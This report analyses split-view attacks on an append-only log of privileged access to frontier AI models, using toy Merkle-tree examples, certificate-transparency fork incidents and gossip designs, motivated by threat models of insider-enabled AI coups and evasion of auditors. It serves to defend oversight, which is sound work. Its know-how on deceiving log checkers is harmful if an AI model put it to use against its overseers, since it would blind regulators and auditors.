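# Split-view defenses for an AI access log checked by only a few auditors

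## The access log, its proofs and the people who check it

An access log is an append-only record of who used a frontier AI model with special privileges, when, and under what approval. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Privileged users can access things ordinary customers cannot: a version of the model without safety filters, the tools for retraining it, or its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. "Append-only" means the operator, who runs the log, may add entries at the end but may never change or delete old ones.

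An operator can break that rule, so engineers have worked out ways for outsiders to check for violations. The best-known logs of this type record web certificates, the signed statements that browsers use to recognize sites, and similar logs now cover software packages. All of them are vulnerable to a split view, in which an operator keeps two versions of one log and shows them to different people. Outsiders can defend against this by comparing the versions they received, or by signing a version before anyone relies on it. Both defenses assume there are many outsiders, but an access log for a frontier model might have only a regulator and one or two auditors.

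### Proposals for logging privileged access

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group in control of the most capable AI systems could seize power with far fewer human helpers than earlier plotters needed. They argue that exclusive access to those systems is one of the conditions that would make this possible, and logging how insiders use the systems is among the safeguards they favor. Logging is directly relevant because a plot of this kind depends on use that nobody outside the group sees.

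Ordinary commercial practice already creates the opportunity, because developers run new models in-house for weeks or months before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company used internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Insiders may also work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Delaney and colleagues want each developer to report periodically who qualifies for which kind of access, roughly how many people hold each kind, how many can reach the unfiltered versions, and whether the company logs all interactions. An access log would have one entry per session, so a regulator could use it to check the totals in those reports.

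Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, are concerned with a different threat, that someone will secretly plant harmful behavior in a model, and they include executives and engineers among the people who might do it. They want several people to authorize a model before it goes into production, with a record of who approved it, what testing took place and how the model should behave. For training data, they suggest write-once drives or storage on a blockchain. A write-once drive in the developer's own building prevents later rewriting, but the developer could still fill two drives with different records.

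*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) comes closest to a working design. It describes a tamper-evident ledger with an append-only store and an interface for auditors, and it comes with open-source code. The ledger covers a model's data, fine-tuning, evaluation and deployment. It also has separate entries for approvals and waivers, including the reasons for them, which most companies leave in email threads. Privileged sessions by named people would fit as another type of event, though they are not the ledger's main focus.

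Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer already runs an access log with outside checkers. Delaney and colleagues cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report's statement that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". They also ask developers whether they log all interactions, which suggests that the answer isn't public. They point as well to Anthropic's statement, in a February 2026 risk report, that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had yet made.

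### Four entries and one root

The proofs rely on hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short fingerprint, or hash, of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can find two inputs that share one. A Merkle tree applies the function first to each entry and then to pairs of hashes until only one hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give exact rules for logs of web certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

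Real hashes are dozens of characters long, so this example uses a toy function that can be worked by hand. It combines a left-hand number x with a right-hand number y by computing 3x + 7y + 1 and keeping the last two digits. In this example, entry 1 records a researcher retraining the model, entry 2 an executive's session with an unfiltered version, entry 3 a safety test, and entry 4 an engineer's request to use the unfiltered version this afternoon. Their hashes are 17, 42, 58 and 93.

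| Hash covers | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3×17 + 7×42 + 1 = 346 | 46 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 3×58 + 7×93 + 1 = 826 | 26 |
| All four (the root) | 3×46 + 7×26 + 1 = 321 | 21 |

A tree head is the operator's signed statement of the log's size and root hash at one moment, here "four entries, root 21". Some systems call it a checkpoint or signed tree head. Because it is signed, the operator cannot later deny making the statement.

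To show that the log contains the engineer's request, entry 4, the operator provides an inclusion proof, which here is two numbers, 58 and 46. Anyone who has the entry can hash it to get 93, combine 58 with 93 to get 26, and combine 46 with 26 to get 21, which matches the signed root. If the operator had never logged the request, and it hashed to, say, 94, the same two numbers would give 33 and then 70, and the check would fail.

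A consistency proof shows that a newer head extends an older one. An outsider who last looked when the log had two entries holds a head with root 46. The operator presents the new head, with four entries and root 21, and supplies the number 26 as the proof. Combining 46 with 26 gives 21. The new root is built from the old one, so the first two entries must be the same in both versions of the log.

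The proof is slightly longer when the old size is not a power of two. A three-entry log has the root 45, which combines 46 with 58. The rules fill the left side of the tree first and leave the odd entry alone on the right. To connect that head with the four-entry one, the operator sends 58, 93 and 46. The checker combines 46 with 58 to get the old root, 45, then combines 58 with 93, and 46 with the result, to get the new root, 21. Both calculations use the same 46 and 58, so the newer log cannot have altered the entries behind them.

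Suppose instead that the operator swaps entry 2, the executive's session, for a harmless record that hashes to 35. The first pair now hashes to 97 and the root becomes 74. Someone who still holds the old head with root 46 will ask for a number that takes 46 to 74. The toy hash function fails to stop the operator here, because 5 works and anyone can solve for it. With a real hash function, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same output, which cryptographers design the function to prevent. The real rules also put one byte in front of every entry and a different byte in front of every pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

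Proofs stay short as a log grows. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof between any earlier head and one covering n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, or 21 for a million entries.

### Who has to read the entries

Four roles surround a log, and they differ in how much they see.

| Role | Task | What it must see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Adds entries, signs tree heads, issues proofs | Everything |
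| Relying party | Acts only when it has proof of logging | The one entry at issue, a head and some hashes |
| Witness | Checks that each head extends the last, then signs it | Heads and hashes |
| Auditor | Reads the entries and judges them | Every entry |

In the worked example, the checker who moved from root 45 to root 21 did a witness's job without seeing any entries. Laurie and colleagues' procedure for this check needs only two tree sizes, two root hashes and the proof. An auditor can do the same check, and can also rebuild the whole tree from the complete list of entries and compare the result with the signed root, to learn whether those entries are the ones the head describes. Only an auditor can notice that the access recorded in entry 2 should never have happened. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for web certificates, calls the auditor's role the monitor. Here,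 "checker" covers both witnesses and auditors.

For web certificates, the relying party is the browser. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that browsers accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate soon, because waiting for inclusion in a log that published one head a day would delay each new certificate by 12 hours on average. This allows a dishonest certificate issuer and a dishonest log operator to work together to give a browser a promise and never publish the certificate. An access log should grow slowly enough for its operator to sign a new head with every entry, so its relying party can wait for a real inclusion proof and refuse promises.

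Anyone may read a log of web certificates, and site owners have reason to, because they want to find certificates issued in their name without permission. Few people will read an access log. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers give regulators the details of their insider-threat defenses in a confidential annex, because a public account could serve as a roadmap for a malicious insider. They subject even total numbers of flagged employees to employment and privacy law. The access log would be more sensitive still, because it would name the people who can reach the weights, making them targets for recruitment or coercion, and would reveal unannounced models to competitors.

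An auditor who reads such entries has to work inside the company in some sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a "low-tech pathway" for this in its glossary, in which auditors work within the organization's trust boundary, for example on corporate devices or in clean rooms, and accept confidentiality obligations. Each additional reader has to be vetted and adds another way for the entries to leak, so the developer and the regulator will both prefer to have few readers. Witnesses raise these problems much less because they don't read entries.

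### A developer, a gate and three checkers

Suppose a developer operates an access log and puts an access gate in front of its most capable model. The engineer of entry 4 asks for a session. The operator writes an entry with the engineer's name, the model version, the purpose, the time and the approver, and adds it to the tree. It then signs a new head and sends it to the gate with an inclusion proof. The gate recomputes the root, checks that the new head extends the last one it accepted, and opens the session.

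A regulator, R, and two auditors, A and B, check the log from outside the company. Nobody else outside the company may read the entries. Every so often, each checker collects the current head, demands a consistency proof linking it to the head it already holds, and reads the new entries for sessions that nobody should have approved. This report assumes that the gate works, because an insider who can get around it leaves no entry and has no need to tamper with the log.

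Suppose the developer wants to hide the executive's session. The operator gives the gate the true log, which has root 21 at four entries, and gives R, A and B the doctored one, which has root 74. Both heads carry valid signatures. The gate's proofs check out against the heads it has seen, and the checkers' proofs check out against theirs, because the operator showed the checkers the false entry 2 from the start and never had to change an entry they had already seen. Auditor A can read all four entries, rebuild the tree, get root 74 and find nothing wrong.

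Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that an operator can circumvent the auditing they describe by showing inconsistent views to different clients. Users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and remedies are outside the scope of the specification.

Every remedy needs somebody who has seen the gate's version of the log, or who refuses to sign a second one, and who will speak up. A public log can draw on anyone who cares to look. In the example there are three candidates, and the developer may be paying two of them while a government directs the third. The case against relying on them runs as follows:

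1. Split-view defenses need many independent checkers.
2. An access log will have only a few.
3. Money, pressure, legal compulsion or control of their systems can capture a few checkers, so that they serve someone else's interest in place of their duty.
4. So the defenses fail.

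## What a split view is, and what it is not

A log has a split view when its operator has signed two tree heads and neither extends the other. One head extends another when the longer log begins with all the entries of the shorter one, in the same order. Heads that differ only in age are harmless. If the gate holds the four-entry head with root 21 while Auditor A holds the two-entry head with root 46, A has fallen behind, and a consistency proof will bring A up to date. No consistency proof can connect the four-entry heads with roots 21 and 74, because a log has only one root at each size.

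*Witness* (2025), the documentation for a program that outsiders run to check and sign heads, explains why an operator would want a split view. The operator could show a list containing malware to the people who rely on the log, and a clean list to the people who check it.

### Why a fork is permanent

Engineers also call a split a fork, because the two versions share a beginning and then diverge. Suppose the operator adds the same fifth entry, with hash 64, to both versions of the developer's log. The gate's root changes from 21 to 12 and the checkers' root from 74 to 71. Entries 3, 4 and 5 are identical in both versions, but the roots still differ because each root depends on all the entries before it.

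Suppose the operator later tries to make the two versions equal. It adds the executive's real record to the checkers' version and the harmless record to the gate's version, each as entry 6. Both versions now hold the same six records, but in different orders. The last pair of entries hashes to 38 in the gate's version and 87 in the checkers', so the roots are 30 and 32. A later head could extend both versions only if entry 2 were both the real record and the harmless one, and nobody can construct such a head with a real hash function.

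The operator therefore has to keep its two audiences apart permanently. It must sign two heads for every new entry, keep track of which version each party has seen, and make sure that no head passes from one side to the other. It can stop only by destroying every copy of the heads on one side. That could be feasible here because the developer's gate is a single system on the developer's own premises, whereas it would be hopeless with a browser that millions of people use.

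### Proof that a stranger can check

Two signed heads of the same size with different roots are complete proof of a split. Anyone can verify the proof with only the operator's public key, without reading any entry or trusting the person who supplied the heads. An auditor could therefore give it to a court or a newspaper, where it would be just as strong.

Proving a fork takes a little more work when the heads have different sizes. Suppose the gate holds a three-entry head with root 45 and the checkers hold the four-entry head with root 74. An outsider can't tell from the two roots alone that anything is wrong. The operator can't supply a consistency proof, but it can say that nobody asked for one. Auditor A can settle the matter because A has the four entries behind root 74 and can compute the hashes 97, 58 and 93 from them. Combining 58 with 93 gives 26, and combining 97 with 26 gives 74,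 so the three hashes belong to the log that the operator signed. Combining 97 with 58 gives 98, which must have been that log's root when it had three entries, but the operator signed 45. The two heads and three hashes prove the fork without disclosing the text of any entry.

### Other ways a log can go wrong

A log can fail its auditors without any fork. Most of these other faults leave much weaker evidence.

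| Fault | How it would look at the developer | What a third party can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Split view | The gate has the executive's session, and the checkers have a harmless record | The two signed heads, with a few hashes if the sizes differ |
| Omission | The executive gets around the gate, and no version has an entry | Nothing in the log |
| Late inclusion | The session takes place on Monday, and the entry appears on Friday | Lateness, if the operator signed a promise and then signed a head after the deadline without the entry |
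| Refusal | The operator signs a head and won't give Auditor B the entries behind it | Nothing; it is B's word against the operator's |
| False entry | Every version records the executive's session as a safety test | That the operator logged those words, but not that they are untrue |
| Corrupted tree | The entries B receives don't hash to the signed root | The mismatch, if the third party can get the entries from the operator directly |

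Omission is the worst of these, because all versions of the log agree and comparing heads can't find it. Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, point out that a log can leave out an entry it has promised to include, and that cryptography can't prevent this. For web certificates, cryptography at least provides evidence afterwards, because anyone who holds the signed promise can compare it with a later head whose entries lack the certificate. An access log whose gate waits for an inclusion proof issues no signed promises, so it produces no such evidence. It relies on the gate to make omission difficult, and anyone who suspects an omission has to look for evidence elsewhere, for example in computing bills or a colleague's testimony.

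Logs have published entries late without forking. In January 2022, a DigiCert log known as CT1 came back online and grew from 24,897,274 entries to 24,899,054. Andrew Ayer, who runs the web-certificate log monitor Cert Spotter, noted in the thread *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* that the new entries were all dated January 4, seven days earlier. For those seven days, auditors could not read entries that the log had promised. Web users can usually tolerate such a delay, but a week might be enough for a plotter with an unfiltered model. An operator can also freeze one checker's view by continuing to send B the old two-entry head while the log grows. The old head is still consistent with the newer ones, so this isn't a split view. B could notice the freeze if the heads carried dates, as those of web-certificate logs do.

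False entries are easier to catch in a web-certificate log than in an access log. Google's *INCIDENT RESPONSE* concerns three certificates with invalid signatures that its Pilot and Aviator logs recorded in November 2015. Anyone who downloads such a certificate can test its signature. If an access log entry gives "safety test" as the purpose of a session, no such test exists, and an auditor would have to compare the entry with what the executive did.

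The best-documented corrupted tree is Yeti 2022, another DigiCert log. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, recounts that on June 30, 2021, the root Cert Spotter computed from the log's first 65,569,149 entries didn't match the signed head for that size. He traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. The operator reported that one bit had shifted before it signed the head. Ayer then flipped each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn and found the single change that made the root match the signed head. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) reports that Google's monitoring had also noticed the fault.

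Yeti had only one version, so there was no split view, but DigiCert still could not repair it. Nobody knows how to find an entry that hashes to the damaged value, and signing a corrected head for the same size would have created a split view, with two signed roots for one size. Anyone could download Yeti's entries and repeat Ayer's calculation, but only the three checkers could do the same with the developer's log. The operator could respond to a reported mismatch by claiming that the auditor had altered the entries before hashing them.

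### What a dishonest operator or auditor cannot do

Dowling and colleagues turned these intuitions into theorems. They describe each kind of cheating as a game in which an adversary plays the operator, chooses all the data, and even chooses its own signing key. The adversary wins if an honest checker's tests accept something contradictory. They consider three such games:

1. The operator presents two different lists of entries, and both match one head.
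2. The operator presents a list that matches a head, along with a valid inclusion proof under the same head for an entry that isn't on the list.
3. The operator presents two heads, a valid consistency proof between them and a matching list for each, but the first list is not the beginning of the second.

For each game, Dowling and colleagues show how to turn any winning strategy into two different inputs with the same hash, so nobody can win without being able to find such a pair. The result applies to any kind of entry, including access records and certificates.

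Under the theorems, the developer can show the gate and the checkers different records only by signing a second, conflicting head. If both sides hold the head with root 21, they are committed to the same four entries. If the checkers' head follows from the gate's by a valid consistency proof, the executive's session must be in the checkers' log too. The theorems don't rule out the developer signing a conflicting head. Dowling and colleagues assume that gossip, in which the parties compare the heads they have been shown, works as intended and that auditors eventually share every head. With three checkers, that is a large assumption. Dowling and colleagues also leave out auditors who find misconduct and keep quiet, which they regard as a matter for contracts, so the theorems don't cover a captured regulator who says nothing.

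Their fourth theorem protects the operator. The log is honest and the adversary is a malicious auditor, who may ask the log to promise entries, add them and supply proofs as often as it likes. To frame the log, the auditor must produce a signed promise, a signed head dated after the deadline, and a list of entries that matches the head but lacks the promised entry. Because the honest log always includes promised entries on time, the auditor would have to forge the log's signature on the promise or the head, or find a second list with the same root, and the proof assumes that nobody can do either.

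The fourth theorem covers only the charge that a promised entry is missing, and the developer's gate doesn't use promises. But a false charge that the developer split its log faces the same obstacle. Suppose a rival company or a hostile government controls Auditor B. To prove the charge, B needs two conflicting heads signed by the developer, and an honest operator never signs the second one. If the developer asks to see the heads and B can't produce them, outsiders can treat the charge as unproven. A developer can therefore accept an auditor it distrusts without worrying that the auditor will invent a fork. That should make it easier to agree on a second or third auditor.

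Signatures still can't refute a claim by B that a session is missing from the log, that the operator withheld entries, or that an entry misstates its purpose. The developer also has to keep its signing key safe, because anyone who steals it can produce a valid signature on a false head. Ayer mentions a web-certificate log whose private key was compromised in 2020. An honest operator that signs two conflicting heads by mistake also creates valid proof against itself.

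### Three logs that forked

That mistake has happened several times, and the browser makers who decide which logs to accept have had to judge the results.

Izenpe, a company that issues web certificates, ran a production log and a test log with the same signing key. On May 14, 2016, Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, reported that he had submitted a certificate to the test log, which few people were likely to watch, and received a promise dated May 10. The certificate became entry 17,891 of the test log and never appeared in the production log, but a browser could not tell which log had made the promise. Ayer confirmed the shared key the same day. Izenpe could have truthfully explained the conflicting heads by saying that they came from two different logs. Ayer argued that accepting this excuse would make Certificate Transparency worthless, because every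 cheating operator could use it. Izenpe admitted the error and closed the test log. On May 18 the Chrome team announced, in Sleevi (2016), *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, that Izenpe's log had presented "two conflicting views" and that Chrome would stop treating it as qualified on May 30.

The security company Venafi forked its log on February 28, 2017, during an outage of Amazon's S3 storage service. The outage stopped the log's backups, but the log kept accepting certificates. When a new server started that evening, it restored the last good backup, which was almost five hours old, and signed a head with 90,161 entries, although the real log had reached 90,167. Venafi says it noticed within about two minutes and took the server down, after nine monitors had received the bad head. Ayer published the two heads that night and showed that the consistency proof between them failed (Ayer (2017), *Venafi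 has produced inconsistent STHs*; an STH is a signed tree head). Kurt Roeckx, another volunteer who collected heads, identified the last head before the fork, which had 90,155 entries. Google's two monitors missed the bad head because they had sampled the log just before and just after it was live.

The incident started an argument about whether a log can stay in use after a fork. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, thought this one could. The good version contained every certificate in the bad one, in a different order, so software could ignore the one bad head. Ayer replied that an operator can't take back a head it has signed. Monitors that had accepted the bad head were now rejecting everything the log added, and an operator with bad intentions could show Google one version and everybody else another, then blame the difference on a technical fault. Ryan Sleevi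 of the Chrome team also leaned toward removal, and was uncomfortable asking everyone who ran a monitor to change their software at short notice.

On March 13, before the question was settled, Venafi's log signed a head with no entries because a new server had failed to find its backup and started empty. Venafi reported this as another inconsistent head. It was a rollback, meaning a later head with fewer entries than an earlier one, and two dated heads are enough to prove that as well. It wasn't a split view under the definition used here, because every log extends an empty one. *Upcoming Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2017) announced on March 14 that the log would lose its qualified status on March 28, which affected fewer than 2,000 certificates.

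The third case involved a log called Trust Asia 2021. Ayer (2020), in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported on November 4, 2020, that the log had signed a head with 228,935 entries and, about two hours later, one with 455,962. He could not obtain a valid consistency proof between them, and the root his monitor had computed for the first 228,935 entries differed from the signed one. Two days later, Roeckx checked his private archive of heads and found that the log had passed 228,935 entries on October 21, and that it had signed the 228,935-entry head within a second of a normal one with 454,600 entries.

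TrustAsia traced the fault to its own stress tests. It had cloned its production system for them, and a misconfigured test machine connected to the live servers, which then stored some entries in the test database. The cloned log had the same identifiers as the real one, so the software could not distinguish them. A Google log engineer thanked the company for its open report, but Chrome still retired the log and a second one affected by the same fault.

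All three operators blamed human or technical error, and nobody in the discussions produced evidence of anything worse. But the evidence would have looked much the same if they had been lying. Two conflicting heads prove that an operator signed both, but they don't show why. Ayer called Venafi's actions indistinguishable from those of a malicious log. A developer caught with a forked access log will also blame a backup or a test machine, and may be telling the truth.

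Browser makers can be strict because losing a log does little harm to web users. Ayer counted seven logs that had failed before Yeti without affecting them. Each certificate carries promises from several logs, so it can still be accepted when one fails. The developer has only one access log, and a regulator can't replace it with a competitor's. After a fork, the operator would have to start a new log with a new key, as Ayer told TrustAsia, and the checkers would have to read both versions and account for every difference. That is feasible for a log with few entries. The regulator and the developer should agree on the procedure before a fork happens, because afterwards the developer will have a strong reason to ask for an exception.

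### One honest auditor

If R and A are captured and only B is honest, whether the view is split still depends on what the operator has signed. The view is split if the gate holds root 21 and B holds root 74, whatever R and A have seen or report.

B is deceived, and so is everyone who relies on three clean reports, including legislators, the public and most of the developer's staff. R and A may not be deceived. The operator might show them the true log and count on their silence. Comparing either one's head with B's would then prove the fork. Or, if they have agreed not to ask questions, the operator might show them the same doctored log it shows B, in which case only the gate holds a conflicting head.

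The developer might also decide not to fork the log, and instead record the executive's session truthfully in a single log that all three checkers can read. R and A would approve the session and B would object. All three would be right about what the log contains, so a split-view defense would detect nothing. The outcome would depend on whether B is free to speak to outsiders and whether anyone listens. A fork is worth the risk only if the developer fears what B would do with the truth, so the developer would have no reason to fork the log if B were captured too.

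If the developer forks the log, all of B's own checks will pass, because every head B receives extends the one before. To detect the fork, B needs one signed head from the other branch, and only the gate, and perhaps R and A, have one.

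## Gossip: checkers comparing the heads they were shown

B can look for a head from the other branch through gossip, in which parties send each other the heads they hold, over a channel the operator does not control, and check for conflicts. Gossip cannot stop the executive's session, because the gate opens it before anyone compares heads. But a fork leaves signed evidence on both branches, and one exchange between parties holding heads from different branches brings that evidence together.

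### Swapping two heads

Suppose Auditor A holds the true four-entry head, root 21, and Auditor B holds the doctored one, root 74. They exchange heads, and each checks the developer's signature on the one it receives. The heads have the same size but different roots, so each auditor now has complete proof of the fork.

A and B will usually hold heads of different sizes, because they collect them at different times. If A has moved on to the five-entry head with root 12, B needs a consistency proof that leads from 74 to 12. Had B held root 21, the operator could have sent 64, the hash of entry 5, because combining 21 with 64 gives 12. Combining 74 with 64 gives 71, so the proof fails. With a real hash function, the operator can't find a number that works, so it will send a wrong one or stop answering.

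A log's refusal to provide a proof is much weaker evidence than two conflicting heads. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, use a different message for each. An "inconsistency message" contains the conflicting heads, and anyone who receives a valid one can stop trusting the log at once. A "warning message" reports a refused proof, and each recipient has to ask the log for the same proof before passing the warning on. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, a draft specification for web-certificate logs, note that outsiders may be unable to tell a missing proof from a network error.

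Auditors of an access log can avoid this problem because they hold the entries, so A can recompute its own root at B's size without asking the operator. Nordberg and colleagues call a full copy of the log the simplest and least efficient way for an auditor to detect a split view. The inefficiency hardly matters here, because an access log with a thousand sessions a day would take almost 180 years to reach the length at which DigiCert's Yeti log failed.

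The parties don't need to exchange their whole history of heads either. Chuat and colleagues observe that a party can discard an old head once it has a proof that a newer one extends it, because any head that conflicts with the old one also conflicts with the new one. A fork from January therefore still shows up if two parties on different branches compare their newest heads in December.

### Gossip between browsers

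The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to compare the heads they were shown. Educated Guesswork quotes the original design, which calls for all clients to gossip with each other and leaves the mechanism to a later document. Researchers then tried to design that mechanism.

Chuat and colleagues used websites as go-betweens. A browser attaches its newest head to an encrypted request, the website's server attaches a head to its reply, and each side checks the two heads against each other. If a government showed everyone in its country a false branch of a log, a single user could reveal the fork by taking a laptop abroad and visiting a participating website.

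One simulation of gossip between browsers and websites covered a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with one user in a thousand taking part, or about 2.5 million browsers. When the parties swapped only heads, their extra requests to the log for proofs equaled 8.58 percent of the browsers' secure connections. When they attached consistency proofs to the heads, the figure fell to 0.0058 percent, because most parties already had the proof they needed. With proofs attached, about 70 percent of the participating browsers held a head from the last 24 hours. That share was still 64 percent when google.com was the only website taking part. The simulation measured how heads spread and did not include an attack.

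In *Quantitative Verification of Certificate Transparency Gossip Protocols* (2020), Oxford, Parker and Ryan calculated how likely these protocols are to detect a split view. Their basic model has five browsers and five servers. The operator has given one browser a false head, and only one server holds the genuine new head. An automated search picked the worst pattern of visits within set limits. In that pattern, each browser made only 1 to 1.5 percent of its gossiping connections to the server with the genuine head. The chance of detection was about 42 percent after twenty rounds of gossip, and detection took 36 rounds on average.

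Detection became much faster when Oxford and colleagues let the servers contact each other directly. In larger versions of that model, the detection rate was roughly the same with 50 browsers as with 200. The traffic was artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about the real web. Detection was delayed because the parties with conflicting heads seldom came into contact, a problem that isn't specific to this model.

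### Three channels and their privacy trouble

Nordberg and colleagues wanted to protect browsers without revealing which websites people visit, and they combined three channels to do it.

- In the channel they call SCT Feedback, a browser stores the log promises and certificates it receives from a website and returns them to the same website on a later visit. The website passes them on to auditors. It learns little about the visitor that it could not already know.
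- In STH Pollination, browsers leave heads at participating websites and pick up heads that others have left there. Auditors collect heads from the same pools.
- In a Trusted Auditor Relationship, a browser sends promises and heads straight to an auditor its user has chosen. Nordberg and colleagues expected this to be the rarest channel, because the auditor receives the user's browsing history.

A log operator could track a browser by giving it a head that no other browser has, then recognizing that browser wherever the head turned up. Nordberg and colleagues therefore had browsers ignore heads more than 14 days old and any log that signs more than one head an hour, which leaves at most 336 usable heads per log. In a reply on the IETF's mailing list, they acknowledged that the 14 days were a guess. A browser that asks the log for a proof also reveals what it has seen, so it has to send the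 request through an intermediary such as the anonymity network Tor. In the IETF's *AD Review* of an earlier version, a reviewer noted that a browser would also link two locations if it received a promise in one and returned it from the other without its user visiting the site.

An attacker who has fooled a browser will also want to push the evidence out of its memory. Ritter's post *A Bit on Certificate Transparency Gossip* describes a browser that can store 30,000 items and deletes at random when full. After an attacker has sent it 51,000 harmless items, there is an even chance that the evidence is gone. Ritter reported that he and his coauthors had found no general fix.

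*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) aims to spare browsers the work of gossiping. Routers and similar equipment would copy any head that passed through them unencrypted. A separate machine would later ask the log to prove those heads consistent, using a route that hides who is asking. The operator could not tell which requester had seen which branch, so it could not tailor its answers.

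To estimate the effect of networks copying heads, Dahlberg and colleagues traced network routes for 20 days from about 3,500 networks. If the world's 32 top-ranked networks had copied heads, they would have covered 31.6 percent of the clients on routes to a Google server and 58.1 percent on routes to a log run by NORDUnet. They acknowledge that the method can't protect a client whose whole connection the attacker controls, and the gate in the developer's building is such a client.

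### Why the web did without it

All these designs needed help from people who had little reason to give it. Websites would have had to install software to benefit their visitors, and network companies would have had to inspect unencrypted traffic while the rest of the internet was moving to encryption. Browsers also have no natural way to find each other. Educated Guesswork contrasts browsers with Apple's iMessage apps, which gossip about a different kind of log because they already exchange messages.

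The complexity of *Gossiping in CT*, a draft by Nordberg and colleagues, didn't help its adoption. Ritter, who had spent more than a year on the draft, called it "perhaps too complicated to be fully implemented". In slides of the same title, Nordberg reported knowing of no browser that had implemented it and of two auditing programs that used parts of it. The draft has since expired. As of December 2023, Educated Guesswork reported no known case of a browser ever gossiping, although Chrome checks a sample of certificates against Google's own records.

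Auditors were in a better position because, as Educated Guesswork points out, services that read every certificate can easily compare heads with each other, much as Ayer and Roeckx did in the Venafi case.

### What gossip needs

Gossip catches a fork under three conditions:

1. Two honest parties hold heads from different branches.
2. They can reach each other over a channel the operator does not control.
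3. They compare heads before the fork has served its purpose, and before the operator can destroy the heads on one branch.

None of these conditions requires more than two honest parties. Gossip on the web needed many browsers because they exchanged heads only by chance, through the websites they happened to visit. A group of n parties contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 2.5 million browsers in Chuat and colleagues' simulation formed about three trillion pairs. R, A and B form only three, so they can compare every pair of heads in every round. Two honest checkers who hold conflicting heads will find out the first time they compare them.

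The privacy problem also disappears, because A's head shows only that A has been auditing the developer, which R and B already know. The checkers can keep every head they receive, so nobody can flush the evidence from their storage. A year of hourly heads takes about two megabytes, at the roughly 250 bytes per head that Ritter allows.

Each checker should also sign the messages it sends, with a key the developer has never held. The developer's signature on a head shows who made the head, but not who sent it. Otherwise, an operator that could intercept A's message could replace the head in it with a newly signed one that agrees with B's.

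### The gate has to take part

An exchange of heads among R, A and B takes little effort, but it misses the attack described earlier, in which all three hold the same doctored log. They will all have root 74 and conclude that nothing is wrong. Gossip among checkers makes the operator show them all the same log, but that log can still be false.

The operator can only manage this if it plans ahead. Suppose the executive's session takes place on Monday, A collects the true head that evening, and the developer decides on Tuesday to hide the session. A's head commits the operator to the real entry 2, so A has to stay on the true branch. B last collected a head on Sunday, so the operator can still give B the doctored version, but the next exchange between A and B exposes the fork. If honest checkers collect heads frequently, it is therefore hard to hide a session after the fact, but frequent collection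 doesn't stop a developer that prepares the doctored entry before the session starts.

The checkers can catch a planned fork only if a head gets from the gate to an honest checker. The gate could sign its newest head with its own key and send it to R, A and B with every session. If the developer's network dropped the message, the checkers would notice the gap, and if the operator swapped the head, the gate's signature would no longer match. The developer must not be able to extract the key, so the checkers would have to inspect the gate or supply the part that holds the key.

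People who use the gate could also pass heads to auditors. The engineer of entry 4, for example, could receive a copy of the head that admitted the session. Because a fork is permanent, every later user would receive a head from the branch that contains the executive's session, and the developer would have to keep all of them from talking to B.

### One or two captured checkers

The table shows what happens when R, or both R and A, serve the developer's interest, assuming that captured checkers keep quiet and tell the others whatever the operator asks.

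| Captured | Honest checkers hold different logs | Honest checkers hold the same false log | Same false log, and the gate's heads get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | At least two of the three pairs conflict | Missed | R, A and B each find the fork |
| R | A and B find the fork | Missed | A and B each find the fork |
| R and A | Can't arise, because B is the only honest checker | Missed | B finds the fork |

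If R is captured, A and B can still compare heads with each other and with R. R may hold the true head, but it will send them one from the doctored branch. If R signs and dates that message, there is a record of the lie, and a regulator employee who later published R's true head from the same day would expose both the regulator and the developer.

With R and A both captured, the gate is the only honest party B can compare heads with. R and A will send B only heads that agree with its own, so B can't detect the deception by asking them more often or demanding better proofs. The gate's head reveals the split view because the gate and B are on different branches. Gossip therefore still works with two of the three checkers captured, provided that the gate is sound, its heads reach B, and B can make the evidence public.

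Premise 1 of the case against these defenses is therefore too strong as it applies to gossip. Detecting a split view takes one honest checker and one honest source of heads from the other branch. On the web, millions of browsers made it likely that such a pair existed. Here the gate can be designed to be one of the pair, but detection then depends heavily on a machine in the developer's building.

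### How long a fork survives

Chuat and colleagues cared more about gossip eventually catching a cheating log than about catching it quickly. That priority suits web certificates, because browsers stop trusting a log that is caught cheating. But a plotter who needs an unfiltered model for only two weeks may not care if auditors discover the cheating in the third week.

A developer that knows the schedule will start its fork just after an exchange, so the longest gap between exchanges matters more than the average. The figures in the table apply when the checkers collect a fresh head just before each exchange. In each round, R, A and B send their heads to one another and the gate sends its head to all three, for a total of nine messages.

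| Exchange | Longest a fork can go unnoticed | Messages in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 365 days | 9 |
| Monthly | 31 days | 108 |
| Daily | 24 hours | 3,285 |
| Hourly | 60 minutes | 78,840 |

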